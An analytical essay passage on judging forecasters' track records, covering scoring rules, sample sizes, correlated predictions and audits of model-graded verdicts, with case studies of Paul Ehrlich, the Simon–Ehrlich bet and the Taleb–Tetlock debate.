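| Target year | Came true | Partly true | Did not come true | Unresolvable | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 516 | 197 | 808 | 27 | 9 |
| 2025 | 299 | 98 | 314 | 30 | 4 |
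| 2029 | 162 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3,876 |

The last row shows that 96% of Hacker News users' graded forecasts for 2029 were right, because a forecast that something will happen by 2029 can come true in any year before then but normally can't fail until 2029 is over. Anyone who grades early will therefore find mostly hits. So far this makes little difference. Leaving out every target year from 2026 onwards lowers the 41% only to 39%. But if another thousand of the pending forecasts came true early, and the site graded only those, the 41% would rise to 50% even though no one's forecasting had improved.

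A third of the forecasts date from 2020, and many of them probably come from a few discussions about the decade ahead, so their outcomes won't be independent. For example, if a hundred people predicted in January 2020 that most offices would still be full in 2022, the pandemic would have made all of them wrong.

The site's front page also matches recent news to old forecasts, which brings back the problem of starting from dramatic events. HN Predictions matches the news that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 to a user's comment of 12 November, which said that it would probably do so that month. More than two weeks before that comment, Marcus had written about what Anthropic left out of its draft S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Another match is "Bitcoin will crash in 2026", which gives no threshold for a crash. With 14,035 forecasts to search,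 the site should be able to find a match for most big news stories.

### Making the verdicts checkable

Each verdict from a model should come with a link to the evidence, as well as the wording, date and rule that any audit needs. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) promises dated, linkable evidence for its verdicts and doesn't count forecasts until they are settled. But it selects "the loudest" predictions, so its score of one hit out of five is weak evidence about AI forecasters in general. Goldblatt's dataset selects forecasts better but has worse evidence for its verdicts. A single record could combine good selection with good evidence.

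The next step is for people to grade a random sample without seeing the model's answers. They should draw it separately from the model's hits and its misses, because a lenient grader makes most of its mistakes among the hits. If the model marks a share $r$ of the predictions as hits, people agree with a share $u$ of those, and they turn a share $v$ of the model's misses into hits, then the corrected hit rate is

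$$h = r\,u + (1-r)\,v$$

Suppose the model marks 60% of predictions as hits, and people agree with 85% of those hits but change 5% of the misses to hits. The corrected hit rate is $0.6 \times 0.85 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.53$. If people check 100 of the model's hits and 100 of its misses, the corrected rate would usually be within about 5 percentage points of the rate they would have found by grading everything. At 13 minutes per prediction, checking these 200 would take about 43 hours, compared with about 480 hours for all 2,218 claims in the Marcus dataset.

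Models can run some of the checks themselves. Habryka's inversion test took him some effort for seven predictions, but with a model it would take very little effort even for thousands. If a model marks both a claim and its opposite as supported, either the claim is too vague to grade or the model grades too leniently. Another check is to remove the forecaster's name and grade the claims again. If the scores change, the model was partly grading the forecaster's reputation.

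None of these checks would catch a prediction that the model failed to extract. To find those, someone has to read a few dozen of the original posts, list the predictions without looking at the model's list, and compare the two. If the model left out a fifth of the predictions, the score might still be about right, as long as it left out the same share of correct and incorrect ones. If it mostly left out the dull ones, the record would be biased towards bold claims, like one compiled by a person who skims.

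## Weighing right predictions against wrong ones

Hits can make up for misses, but how many hits it takes depends on how hard the predictions were, how sure the forecaster was and how much was at stake. Suppose an auditor correctly grades every prediction a columnist ever made and counts 60 hits and 40 misses. If the hits were things every reader already expected, and the misses were confident warnings about war and recession, readers would have been better off without the column.

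### A thousand claims at 99%

A hypothetical commentator makes 1,000 claims, each with 99% confidence. Of these, 990 are trivial, such as "France will still have a president next month", and all come true. The other ten are about questions on which informed people disagree, such as whether a particular bank will fail, and all turn out false.

This commentator is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 99% of the claims came true. The Brier score is

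$$BS = \frac{990 \times (0.99-1)^2 + 10 \times (0.99-0)^2}{1000} = \frac{0.099 + 9.801}{1000} = 0.0099$$

which looks superb. Yet readers who wanted help with a question they couldn't answer themselves got a wrong answer every time, and would have done better to toss a coin.

A commentator can build up such a record without trying to cheat, because people who write a lot state many obvious things in passing. This is how Gary Marcus got credit for remarking that a cat doesn't have human hands.

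Comparing the score with a baseline helps if the baseline is sensible. A rival who knew nothing and said 99% to everything would also score 0.0099, so the commentator has shown no skill. A more realistic rival says 99% to the trivial claims and 50% to the contested ones, admitting ignorance about them. That rival scores 0.0026, so the commentator's error is nearly four times as large.

The two forecasters have the same score on each trivial claim, so the whole gap comes from the contested claims, where the commentator is worse by 0.73 per claim. Adding another thousand trivial claims would leave the total gap at 7.3 but halve the average gap, so an auditor who reports only averages can still make the commentator look harmless.

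The simplest remedy is to report the contested claims separately. None of the ten was right, and their Brier score was 0.98. Betting odds or surveys from the time are the best guide to which claims were contested.

Even a forecaster who never says anything trivial can improve their average score by choosing easier questions over the uncertain ones that most people would want help with. A forecaster who knew the exact chance of every event could have an average Brier score of 0.09. Forecasting any event with a true chance between 10% and 90% would, on average, make that score worse, because even a perfect forecast of such an event has an expected score above 0.09.

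### How much a confident miss counts

A likelihood ratio shows how much more a miss at 99% should count than a miss at 60%. Take two explanations of a forecaster's results on contested questions: either the stated probabilities are accurate, or the forecaster is right only half the time, whatever confidence they express. After a miss, the ratio is

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{miss} \mid \text{right half the time})}{P(\text{miss} \mid \text{stated probability is accurate})}$$

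To weigh a miss, divide 0.5, the probability a coin flip would give to what happened, by the probability the forecaster gave it. The ratio is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for a miss at 60%, which is hardly any evidence against the forecaster, and 0.5/0.01 = 50 for a miss at 99%.

| Confidence in a prediction that failed | Likelihood ratio | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.25 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
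| 90% | 5 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 50 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 0.998 | 6.91 |

Hits count in the forecaster's favour, but each counts for less than a miss. A hit at 99% favours the forecaster by a factor of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so it takes six to outweigh one miss. At 60%, two are enough. More hits are needed if the suspicion is milder. For someone who suspects that the forecaster's "99%" really means 90%, a miss counts 10 to 1 against the forecaster and a hit only 1.1 to 1 in favour, so it takes 25 hits to outweigh one miss.

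The commentator's ten misses, if independent, would together favour the coin-tossing explanation by about 10<sup>17</sup> to 1. But if all ten followed from one mistaken belief, such as expecting a recession, they are closer to a single miss, and the ratio is closer to 50 to 1.

The *logarithmic score* in the last column is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. As with the Brier score, lower is better. The two scores differ most for forecasters who are nearly certain. A miss at 99.9% ought to be ten times rarer than a miss at 99%, but the Brier score is nearly the same for both because it can never exceed 1. The logarithmic score rises by 2.3 each time the stated probability of the actual outcome falls by a factor of ten. If two people forecast the same events, the difference between their total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of their likelihood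 ratio.

The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for a miss at 100%, so someone who once wrongly said "definitely" about a train would rank below someone who was wrong about everything at 99%. The Brier score penalizes confident misses less, which suits ordinary questions where nobody will act differently on 99% and 99.9%. The logarithmic score is better when that difference matters, as it does for the safety of a dam. Neither score solves the problem of trivial claims, because the commentator's average logarithmic score is 0.056, which is what an honest forecaster would expect after saying 99% every time.

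### The forecaster who says nothing will happen

Forecasters can easily collect hits by predicting that things will stay as they are. In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines a futurist who responds to every press release about flying cars or cryptocurrency by saying that it won't change anything, and who ends up with the best Brier score. Alexander complains that a rock with "NOTHING EVER CHANGES OR IS INTERESTING" carved on it would have done equally well.

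This futurist has zero skill relative to the baseline, because the baseline is the rock, and the futurist makes the same predictions. The rock may still be useful. Alexander recommends a similar one to people who are often tempted by ridiculous-sounding ideas, but he sees no reason to employ an expert to repeat what it says.

A more worrying story is about a volcano with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. Honest vulcanologists study the lava and occasionally say it looks odd, while members of a secret cult always say the volcano is not erupting. The queen punishes false alarms and promotes the cultists, so when the volcano erupts five hundred years later, all the advisers are cultists. At those odds, there is a 61% chance of no eruption in five centuries, so a dynasty could promote the wrong people for all that time without finding out.

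A better scoring rule would help the queen a little. Suppose that the lava looks odd in one year out of a hundred, and that the chance of an eruption is 5% in those years and 0.05% in all others. One adviser states these probabilities, and another says 0.1% every year. In the long run, the first adviser's Brier score is only about 2% better, although only that adviser can tell the queen which years are more dangerous. The first adviser's logarithmic score is about 21% better. With either rule, the difference would take many centuries to show up.

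Alexander's other worry is false confidence. Someone who starts out 99.9% sure that a new disease won't become a pandemic asks several experts, hears them all agree, and becomes 99.999% sure. If the experts were relying on the same rule of thumb, the person has learned nothing, because an expert who would have given the same answer regardless of the evidence provides a likelihood ratio of 1.

One can check a forecaster without waiting for an eruption by seeing whether their probabilities ever change. A vulcanologist who went from 0.05% to 5% and back was at least responding to something. The check isn't conclusive, because a careful expert may examine ten scares and find that all ten deserve the same dismissal. One has to read the forecaster's reasons to tell that expert from someone who dismisses every scare without examining it.

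### Taleb and Tetlock on yes-or-no questions

The scores described so far give a missed eruption and a missed train the same weight. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, thinks this makes yes-or-no forecasting records nearly worthless for serious risks. Philip Tetlock, after his study of political experts, ran forecasting tournaments made up of yes-or-no questions. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) distinguished bets that pay a fixed amount from real-world exposures, where the gain or loss depends on the event's size. They have since fallen out over what this distinction implies.

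Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who predicts that the market will go up. His boss is furious to discover that he has bet on a fall. Suppose the market has a 90% chance of rising by 1% and a 10% chance of falling by 20%. A forecast of "up" will be right nine times out of ten, but betting on a rise will lose 1.1% on average.

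The general point needs a little mathematics. Let $X$ be the harm that an event does, $K$ a threshold, and $P_x$ the probability that the harm exceeds $x$. The expected harm from everything above the threshold is

$$G_K = K P_K + \int_K^{\infty} P_x\,dx$$

The first term is the probability of crossing the threshold multiplied by the harm at the threshold. The second is the additional harm from events that go far beyond it. For quantities like human height, which stay close to the average, the second term hardly matters at high thresholds. Other quantities have *fat tails*, meaning that very large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. If $P_x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, the expected harm is $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ times the first term. This factor is 1.5 when $\alpha = 3$ and nearly 8 when $\alpha = 1.15$.

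When $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the expected harm is infinite, and *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) puts both wars and pandemics well below 1. The number of deaths can't actually be infinite, but in practice the average depends almost entirely on a few enormous events, and we can learn very little about those from a record of forecasting smaller ones. If two people both give a 10% chance of "war", they get the same Brier score even if one is thinking of a border clash and the other of millions of deaths.

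Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments were never meant to measure such risks. American intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would be resolved in the near future. The organisers chose questions about events that experts had given a 10% to 90% chance beforehand, which also kept out trivial claims. On more than 400 such questions over four years, Tetlock's programme had Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, including a market of analysts with classified information.

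Tetlock and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. Their own work improves forecasters' ability to tell real threats from false ones, while Taleb's is about how many false alarms to tolerate. They illustrate this with hypothetical figures, roughly based on tournament results, for "superforecasters" (the best participants) and regular ones:

| Share of real threats flagged | Share of harmless cases flagged by superforecasters | Share of harmless cases flagged by regular forecasters |
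|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

These figures support Taleb's position more than Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. Skill halves the false alarms for someone content to catch half the threats, but makes little difference for someone determined to catch 99% of them, as one might be when civilisation is at risk. But no society can act on nine out of every ten harmless scares. Tetlock and colleagues argue that we need some way to dismiss implausible worst cases, or anyone with a frightening story could block anything from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Dismissing such cases requires a judgement of probability, even if nobody writes it down.

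Taleb and colleagues answer that a warning is not a prediction, and ask whether anyone would act differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea went from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues ask what an American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic had gone from 1% to 10%. Both could be right. A precaution that costs $1 billion and reliably prevents a $20 billion loss is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 5%, so going from 1% to 10% changes the decision, but going from 15% to 17% doesn't. Making the decision requires both the probability, which Tetlock insists on, and the size of the loss, which Taleb insists on.

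(They also argued about each other's track records. Tetlock and colleagues challenged Taleb to publish the results of his investment strategy. Taleb and colleagues called it unscientific to rely on a single track record, and then asked why the superforecasters weren't rich.)

Tetlock and colleagues concede that their methods probably lose power as events become rarer, and that nobody has tested how quickly. They also accept that very large risks call for forecasts of the whole range of outcomes, and for something like the logarithmic score. A good tournament record is therefore solid evidence of how well someone answers similar questions, but much weaker evidence of how well they judge how bad a disaster could get. Testing that judgement would require asking forecasters for the chances of different death tolls, such as more than a million and more than a hundred million.

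### What Paul Ehrlich predicted

The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich stated the size of the events he predicted. When he died on 13 March 2026, aged 93, obituaries disagreed sharply about how to weigh his record.

*The Population Bomb*, which Paul Ehrlich wrote with his wife Anne in 1968, begins with the claim that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". It predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death "in spite of any crash programs", as quoted in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Goldberg, 2026). Six years later, according to the Hoover Institution, the Ehrlichs raised their prediction to a billion deaths by the mid-1980s. By then, much of the period covered by the first forecast had passed with far fewer deaths than predicted.

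*The response to Paul Ehrlich's death* (Nater, 2026) puts the real toll of famine since the late 1960s at several million deaths. Nater defends Ehrlich and writes for Population Connection, a campaign group that Ehrlich helped to found. Ehrlich also wrote that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate, but the rate fell from 17 per 1,000 people in 1960 to 7 in 2019, according to the Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb*.

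Luu lists several of Ehrlich's more specific predictions. In 1970 he said all important animal life in the sea would be extinct in ten years. He wrote that India "couldn't possibly" feed 200 million more people by 1980, but India's population later doubled while the average person's diet improved. In 1971 he said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000.

Ehrlich's prediction about England shows why confidence and difficulty both matter. Even money means 50%, so the prediction scores 0.25, the mildest of the misses. A rival who had been certain that England would survive would be ahead of Ehrlich by a likelihood ratio of only 2. But the judgement was terrible despite its mild score, because nobody in 1971 had good reason to give England less than an excellent chance of lasting another 29 years.

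Ehrlich was less certain in some parts of the book than in others. American Vision quotes a passage from the first edition in which he allows that the optimists might be right, in which case the existing misery would merely continue for a couple of decades. If the pessimists were right, massive famines would come "certainly by the early 1980's". He thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists. A grader who used only this passage might put Ehrlich's confidence at 70% or 80%, while one who used the opening would put it close to 100%. It seems fair to print both and give more weight to the opening, since he chose to put it first.

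Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, calls Ehrlich's warnings overstated but "at least plausible at the time". Other prominent scientists had also warned that population might outgrow the food supply. Even Norman Borlaug, a leader of the Green Revolution, which brought high-yield wheat and rice to poorer countries, said in his 1970 Nobel lecture that the Green Revolution was only a temporary reprieve. But the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn't* (2026) points out that the Green Revolution had begun in the early 1960s and that Ehrlich ignored it. So he had good reason to worry about famine in 1968, but not to rule out that the Green Revolution, already under way, could prevent it.

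The same article states that Ehrlich was "0-for-30" in his extinction predictions, without listing the thirty. Most of his famine predictions rested on one mistaken belief, that farmers could not keep up with population growth, so they are closer to one very large miss than to dozens of separate ones. Raising the predicted death toll in 1974 was a further mistake, because by then he had some results to learn from.

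### What his defenders say he got right

Nater accepts that the famine predictions failed, but describes Ehrlich's warnings about environmental devastation, resource shortages and conflicts, pandemics and nuclear risk as "pretty spot-on". According to Population Connection, Ehrlich also thought the book's warnings about *the potential for* such disasters had held true, and that in some respects it had been too optimistic.

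A warning that something could happen can hardly turn out wrong, so it doesn't deserve much credit. The warning about nuclear war is on the list of things that held true, even though there has been no nuclear war since 1968. Pandemics have happened, but an influenza pandemic began in the year the book came out, so predicting more of them meant predicting that things would go on as before.

The journalist Dan Gardner, whose criticisms Luu quotes, made a related complaint about Ehrlich's claims to have foreseen AIDS and global warming. Ehrlich had expected disease to spread because of overcrowding and starvation, which is not how AIDS emerged. Global warming was one of several possibilities he described, so if he takes credit for that one, he should also accept blame for the others.

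He still deserves some credit for his warnings about the environment. He was drawing attention to pollution and damage to ecosystems when many people weren't interested, and both have become central concerns. A full record would count these warnings as right in direction, but with few dates or numbers to check. They would not offset his famine predictions, which included both dates and numbers.

### Does success in another field make up for it?

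Stanford Magazine's *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth* (2026) calls a 1964 paper by Ehrlich and the botanist Peter Raven Ehrlich's most important scholarship. The paper introduced co-evolution, the idea that interacting species shape each other's development. Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* in Nature explains that the two men interpreted puzzling chemicals in plants as part of a contest with the insects that eat them. Later research found that other factors matter more, but the paper still influences the field.

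Goldberg and Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, both used the headline "wrong about everything", which is false if it means Ehrlich's whole career. The opposite mistake is to let his work on butterflies obscure his failed predictions of famine. Demsas was responding to a tribute in the scientific journal PNAS on 18 November 2026, which called Ehrlich a "visionary" and gave *The Population Bomb* a single paragraph, with the words "failed predictions" in quotation marks.

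Ehrlich's science counts in an obituary, which weighs up a life. Dorling weighs his work on co-evolution and his encouragement of contraception against his influence on forced sterilisation in India and on China's one-child policy. The science counts for little when someone is deciding whether to believe a famine forecast. Ehrlich's field studies, which Mongabay (2026) describes as meticulously patient, concerned insects that he could observe and count year after year. Forecasting famine also required knowledge of crop breeding, trade and family size, and he got no comparable practice at it.

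Critics can misapply this point too. Dorling says Ehrlich was bad at mathematics and cites Ehrlich's formula $I = PAT$, in which environmental impact is population times affluence times technology. Affluence is total consumption ($C$) divided by population, so $P$ cancels and leaves $I = CT$, and Dorling concludes that impact has nothing to do with population. But total consumption is population times consumption per person, so if each person consumes the same amount, twice as many people will consume twice as much. The formula may be too crude to be useful, but it isn't a mathematical error, and a grader shouldn't count it among Ehrlich's misses.

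### Is being early partly right?

The New York Times called Ehrlich's predictions "premature", and Stanford Magazine wrote that some of them may have been "premature or wrong". The Washington Examiner objected strongly to the word "premature" because it implies that the famines Ehrlich predicted are still coming.

One way to test whether a failed prediction was merely premature is to check whether the predicted event has been getting closer. By the Washington Examiner's figures, about 37% of the world's people suffered from hunger in 1970 and about 8% in 2024, so "premature" is much too generous a word for the predictions of famine. It is a fairer word for the predictions about the environment. Nater reports that humanity has now crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", which some scientists use as limits for safe human activity, and argues that modern farming prevented the famines at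 nature's expense.

That argument might be correct, and mass starvation could still come. This would support Ehrlich's general belief in limits, but it wouldn't make his forecast for the 1970s nearly right. Ehrlich had decades to revise his views but revised them little. In 2015, long after losing a famous bet on metal prices, he said his language would be "even more apocalyptic today".

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

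A warning can lead people to prevent the event it predicts. Suppose an engineer says that a dam will burst by spring unless the operators lower the water. They lower it, and the dam holds. An auditor should count the prediction as neither a hit nor a miss, because the outcome doesn't show what would have happened if the water had stayed high. The best evidence is whatever an inspection of the dam reveals.

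A forecaster can use this defence only if they said beforehand that action could prevent the disaster. People must also have acted at least partly because of the warning, and their action must have been large enough to matter. Otherwise anyone who predicted a catastrophe that didn't happen could claim to have prevented it.

Ehrlich's famine predictions do badly on all of this. He wrote that hundreds of millions would die despite any crash programme. The Green Revolution was under way before his book appeared, so the book can't have started it. Forty years later, he told Publishers Weekly that advances such as the Green Revolution had been more successful than he and Anne expected, which sounds more like admitting an error than claiming to have been effective.

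The book did affect birth control, through both voluntary contraception and coercion, but too slowly to explain why the famines predicted for the 1970s never came. Demsas reports that India sterilised more than 8 million people in 1976 and 1977. Even if each operation had prevented two births before 1980, India would have had about 16 million fewer people to feed, and Ehrlich thought it could not feed another 200 million.

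Luu had expected Ehrlich to argue that his work had averted the crisis, and was surprised that he insisted it was still coming. The book could instead have helped cause famine, because Ehrlich supported a scheme to end food aid to countries that the scheme's inventors considered hopeless, including India and Egypt. Gardner thinks that both would almost certainly have suffered famines if donors had agreed. Ehrlich's prediction would then have counted as a hit, partly because people had believed him.

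## How many predictions it takes to tell skill from luck

Ten predictions are too few to reliably distinguish a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. The 60% forecaster will get at least seven out of ten right on 38% of attempts, and the 70% forecaster is only 1.24 times as likely to get exactly seven. Most of the track records that people argue about are not much longer than ten predictions.

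### Telling 70% from 60%

Suppose the typical commentator on some subject is right 60% of the time, and we want to test whether a particular commentator does better. Statisticians usually require that the test wrongly find a difference only 5% of the time if the commentator's true hit rate is 60%, and that it detect the difference 80% of the time if the true rate is 70%. They call the second requirement 80% *power*.

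After $n$ independent predictions, luck typically moves the observed hit rate away from the true rate $p$ by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, the *standard error*. The rest takes three steps:

1. For a 60% forecaster the standard error is $0.490/\sqrt{n}$. Luck moves the result by more than 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time, so we set the bar at $0.60 + 1.96 \times 0.490/\sqrt{n}$.
2. For a 70% forecaster the standard error is $0.458/\sqrt{n}$. Such a forecaster finishes above $0.70 - 0.84 \times 0.458/\sqrt{n}$ on 80% of attempts, so the bar can't be higher than that.
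3. Setting the two expressions equal gives the smallest $n$ that meets both requirements:

$$\sqrt{n} = \frac{1.96 \times 0.490 + 0.84 \times 0.458}{0.70 - 0.60} \approx 13.45, \qquad n \approx 181$$

With about 180 predictions, a forecaster must get about 67% right to show skill rather than luck. The *State of AI Report*, at ten predictions a year, would need 18 years to make that many. With only 50 predictions, the threshold is higher, and a forecaster whose true hit rate is 70% has less than a one in three chance of reaching it.

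Halving the difference in accuracy roughly quadruples the number of predictions needed to detect it. It takes about 740 predictions to tell someone who is right 65% of the time from someone who is right 60% of the time. It takes only about 47 to tell 70% accuracy from coin flipping, but most pundits have fewer than that. The 26 pundits in the Hamilton College study averaged 18 predictions each. With so few, someone who was right 70% of the time would be distinguishable from coin flipping only about a third of the time, so some of the pundits who did no better than a coin may have been fairly good.

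### When many people are guessing

These calculations assume that we picked the forecaster before seeing the results, but usually we pick them afterward, because of their record. If 1,000 people guess the outcomes of ten even-odds events, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right, so on average about one person will, and about ten more will get nine. A journalist who interviews the person with the perfect record will be impressed, even though there was a 62% chance that at least one of the 1,000 would get all ten right by luck.

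How strongly a perfect record suggests skill depends on how many of the forecasters are good. If ten of the 1,000 could predict such events correctly 90% of the time, three or four of them would get all ten predictions right, and most perfect records would belong to skilled forecasters. If only one of the 1,000 were that good, a perfect record would still be due to luck about three times out of four.

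The film-maker Michael Moore became famous as a forecaster because of one election. In July 2016 he wrote that Donald Trump was certain to win the presidency, and after Trump won, the media asked Moore to explain what would happen next. *Judging the Prognosticators* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2016) points out that a coin flip would have had an even chance of picking Trump. So many people comment on American elections that plenty of them were bound to get it right, just as some economists were bound to predict the 2008 financial crisis. One widely praised poll predicted Trump's victory but greatly overestimated his share of the vote.

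In August of that year, with Trump's campaign in trouble, Moore wrote that Trump was sabotaging himself so he could quit before the election. In October, when Hillary Clinton was surging in the polls, Moore tweeted that his July essay had stirred millions of people to act. He could have cited one of these statements whatever the result. In 2012, he had predicted that Mitt Romney would win.

If the July essay counts as his forecast for 2016, Moore had one hit and one miss. He then predicted that Trump would resign or be impeached before his term ended. The House impeached Trump in December 2019, but the Senate acquitted him and he served the full four years. Taken literally, the prediction was correct, which gives Moore two hits out of three. Someone guessing by coin flip would do at least that well half the time.

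Even with proper scoring, luck can decide who wins a large contest. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a contest in which 300 people gave probabilities for the same 100 events. Their typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The most accurate contestants never won, and the winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy.

The best forecasters in the simulation all gave nearly the true probabilities, so they got nearly the same score. The weaker ones gave probabilities that were too high or too low, and there were enough of these forecasters that at least one happened to err towards what actually occurred. If every event has a true chance of 50%, a perfect forecaster's squared errors over 100 questions add up to exactly 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random averages 26, but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster.

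The result depends on some contestants being nearly perfect forecasters. When Aldous set everyone's typical error to at least 15 points, the better contestants won more often, though less often than one might expect. He also assumed that people's errors are independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, which probably produces fewer lucky winners.

### Fifty predictions from one idea

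A commentator who believes that the dollar is about to collapse might make fifty predictions based on that belief, about gold, inflation, import prices, foreign sales of American bonds and so on. Most of them will come true or fail together, depending on whether the dollar collapses. Fifty such results therefore contain much less information than fifty independent ones.

To see how much less, suppose each result has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of results has a correlation of $\rho$. Each result is linked to $n-1$ others, so the variance of the average is

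$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

With independent predictions it would be just $\sigma^2/n$. The number of independent predictions that would give the same precision is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Fifty predictions with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to $50/15.7$, or about 3.2, independent predictions. Making more predictions from the same idea adds little, because the equivalent number can never exceed $1/\rho$, and even a thousand would be equivalent to only 3.3.

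A commentator with no skill, whose predictions each have an even chance of coming true, would get 40 out of 50 right less than once in 10,000 attempts if the predictions were independent. If the correlation between them were 0.3, it would happen more than once in ten. So a commentator whose predictions all rest on one idea can have a very high hit rate and still have shown only that the idea worked once. Similarly, a run of failures like Ehrlich's famine predictions may be evidence of only one mistake.

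The number of independent predictions that a columnist's fifty are worth depends heavily on the correlation between them, which nobody knows exactly. At a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about eight. An auditor can still group predictions when the failure of one would make another much less likely to come true, and report the number of groups beside the number of predictions. Tournament designers can avoid much of this problem by choosing unrelated questions, as Bosse and colleagues recommend, but an auditor can't, because columnists choose their own subjects.

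A forecaster with only one idea can still build a long record. An economist whose theory correctly separated the banks that failed from those that survived, in twenty countries over several decades, would have tested it many times. The dollar commentator's fifty predictions amount to only one test of an idea.

### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

The most famous bet about the environment had the same weakness. The economist Julian Simon offered to accept Ehrlich's even-money bet against England's survival or, more realistically, to bet that raw materials would not become more expensive. Simon let his opponent choose the materials and the period. Ehrlich, advised by John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and in 1980 they agreed on a period of ten years.

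The bet covered $200 worth of each of five metals. If the basket's inflation-adjusted price rose above the original $1,000, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if it fell below, Ehrlich would pay Simon. All five metals became cheaper and the basket lost nearly 58% of its real value, so in 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

A recession or a change in the cost of energy can move the prices of all five metals at once, and the bet covered the same ten years for each. It is therefore safer to count the five correct predictions as one result, which someone tossing a coin would have had an even chance of getting right.

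Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, asked what would have happened in other years. They used prices from 1900 to 2008, bought an imaginary equal-value basket of the same metals in each possible starting year, and followed its real price:

| | Ten-year bets | 25-year bets |
|---|---|---|
| Periods in the data | 99 | 84 |
| Share Ehrlich would have won | 61.6% | 59.5% |
| Average change in the basket's real price | +12.8% | +15.0% |

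Kiel and colleagues conclude that it is better to be lucky than good. The decade Ehrlich actually bet on was among his 15 worst, and his best would have been 1998 to 2008.

That is a fair comment on Simon's timing, but the 99 periods overlap, so they are not 99 separate tests. The bet starting in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with the one starting in 1951. The data contain only about ten decades that don't overlap, so Ehrlich's 61.6% is roughly as informative as six wins out of ten, and a fair coin would come up heads at least six times in ten tosses 38% of the time. In an earlier decade-by-decade count of the twentieth century by McClintick and Emmett, which Kiel and colleagues cite, Simon won five of the ten decades by large margins. He would also have won a single bet over the whole century.

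The average price change is also sensitive to individual decades. Kiel and colleagues put it at 10.5% in an earlier version of *Luck or Skill?* (2009), with data ending in 2007. Including 2008 added only one ten-year period but raised the average to 12.8%. If the other figures stayed the same, the basket's price must have more than tripled during that decade.

Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treat Simon as an investor betting against Ehrlich's portfolio of metals. They argue that he should have insisted on including as many materials as possible, because a few prices can easily rise by chance even when the general trend is down. Ehrlich would still have lost with a broader basket, because its price also fell.

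The price of a larger basket would still reflect more than scarcity, because metal prices also depend on booms, cartels, speculation and wars. Simon argued that shortages tend not to last because high prices encourage people to find new supplies and substitutes. The result of the bet mildly supports that argument. It is little evidence about famine, fisheries or the climate, so Kiel and colleagues are right that it can't justify opposing environmental regulation. Their own figures can't show that Ehrlich was right about those subjects either.

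Simon and Ehrlich never agreed on a rematch. *Truth Serum* describes a list of new bets that Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered in 1995. Simon refused because he thought the measures had too little to do with human well-being. He compared his own position to predicting that athletes would do better at the next Olympics, and theirs to betting on something like the condition of the track. By then they disagreed largely about which facts would count.

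### Passing a calibration test without knowing the subject

Even thousands of independent forecasts can prove very little if the test is too easy. Suppose it rains on every second day, and compare three people forecasting the weather:

| Forecast on dry days | Forecast on rainy days | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | yes | 0.25 |
| 10% | 90% | no | 0.01 |
| 0% | 100% | yes | 0 |

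The person who always says 50% passes a calibration test but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. The one who says 10% or 90% fails the test, because it rained on every "90%" day, but is nearly as useful as the perfect forecaster. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, split the Brier score into a calibration part and a *refinement* part. Refinement, the part that reflects expertise, is the error that remains after replacing each stated probability with the frequency that actually followed it. Here it is 0.25 for the person who always says 50% and zero for the other two, who both separate wet days from dry ones perfectly.

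The person who says 50% had to know how often it rains, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that. Using only a record of past forecasts and outcomes, someone can produce forecasts that become almost perfectly calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather.

This is surprising because an opponent who controls the weather could defeat any fixed forecasting rule by making it rain whenever the rule gives a chance below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be off by at least 50 percentage points. The forecaster can prevent this by choosing at random between probabilities, so that the opponent knows the rule but can't tell which number it will produce that day.

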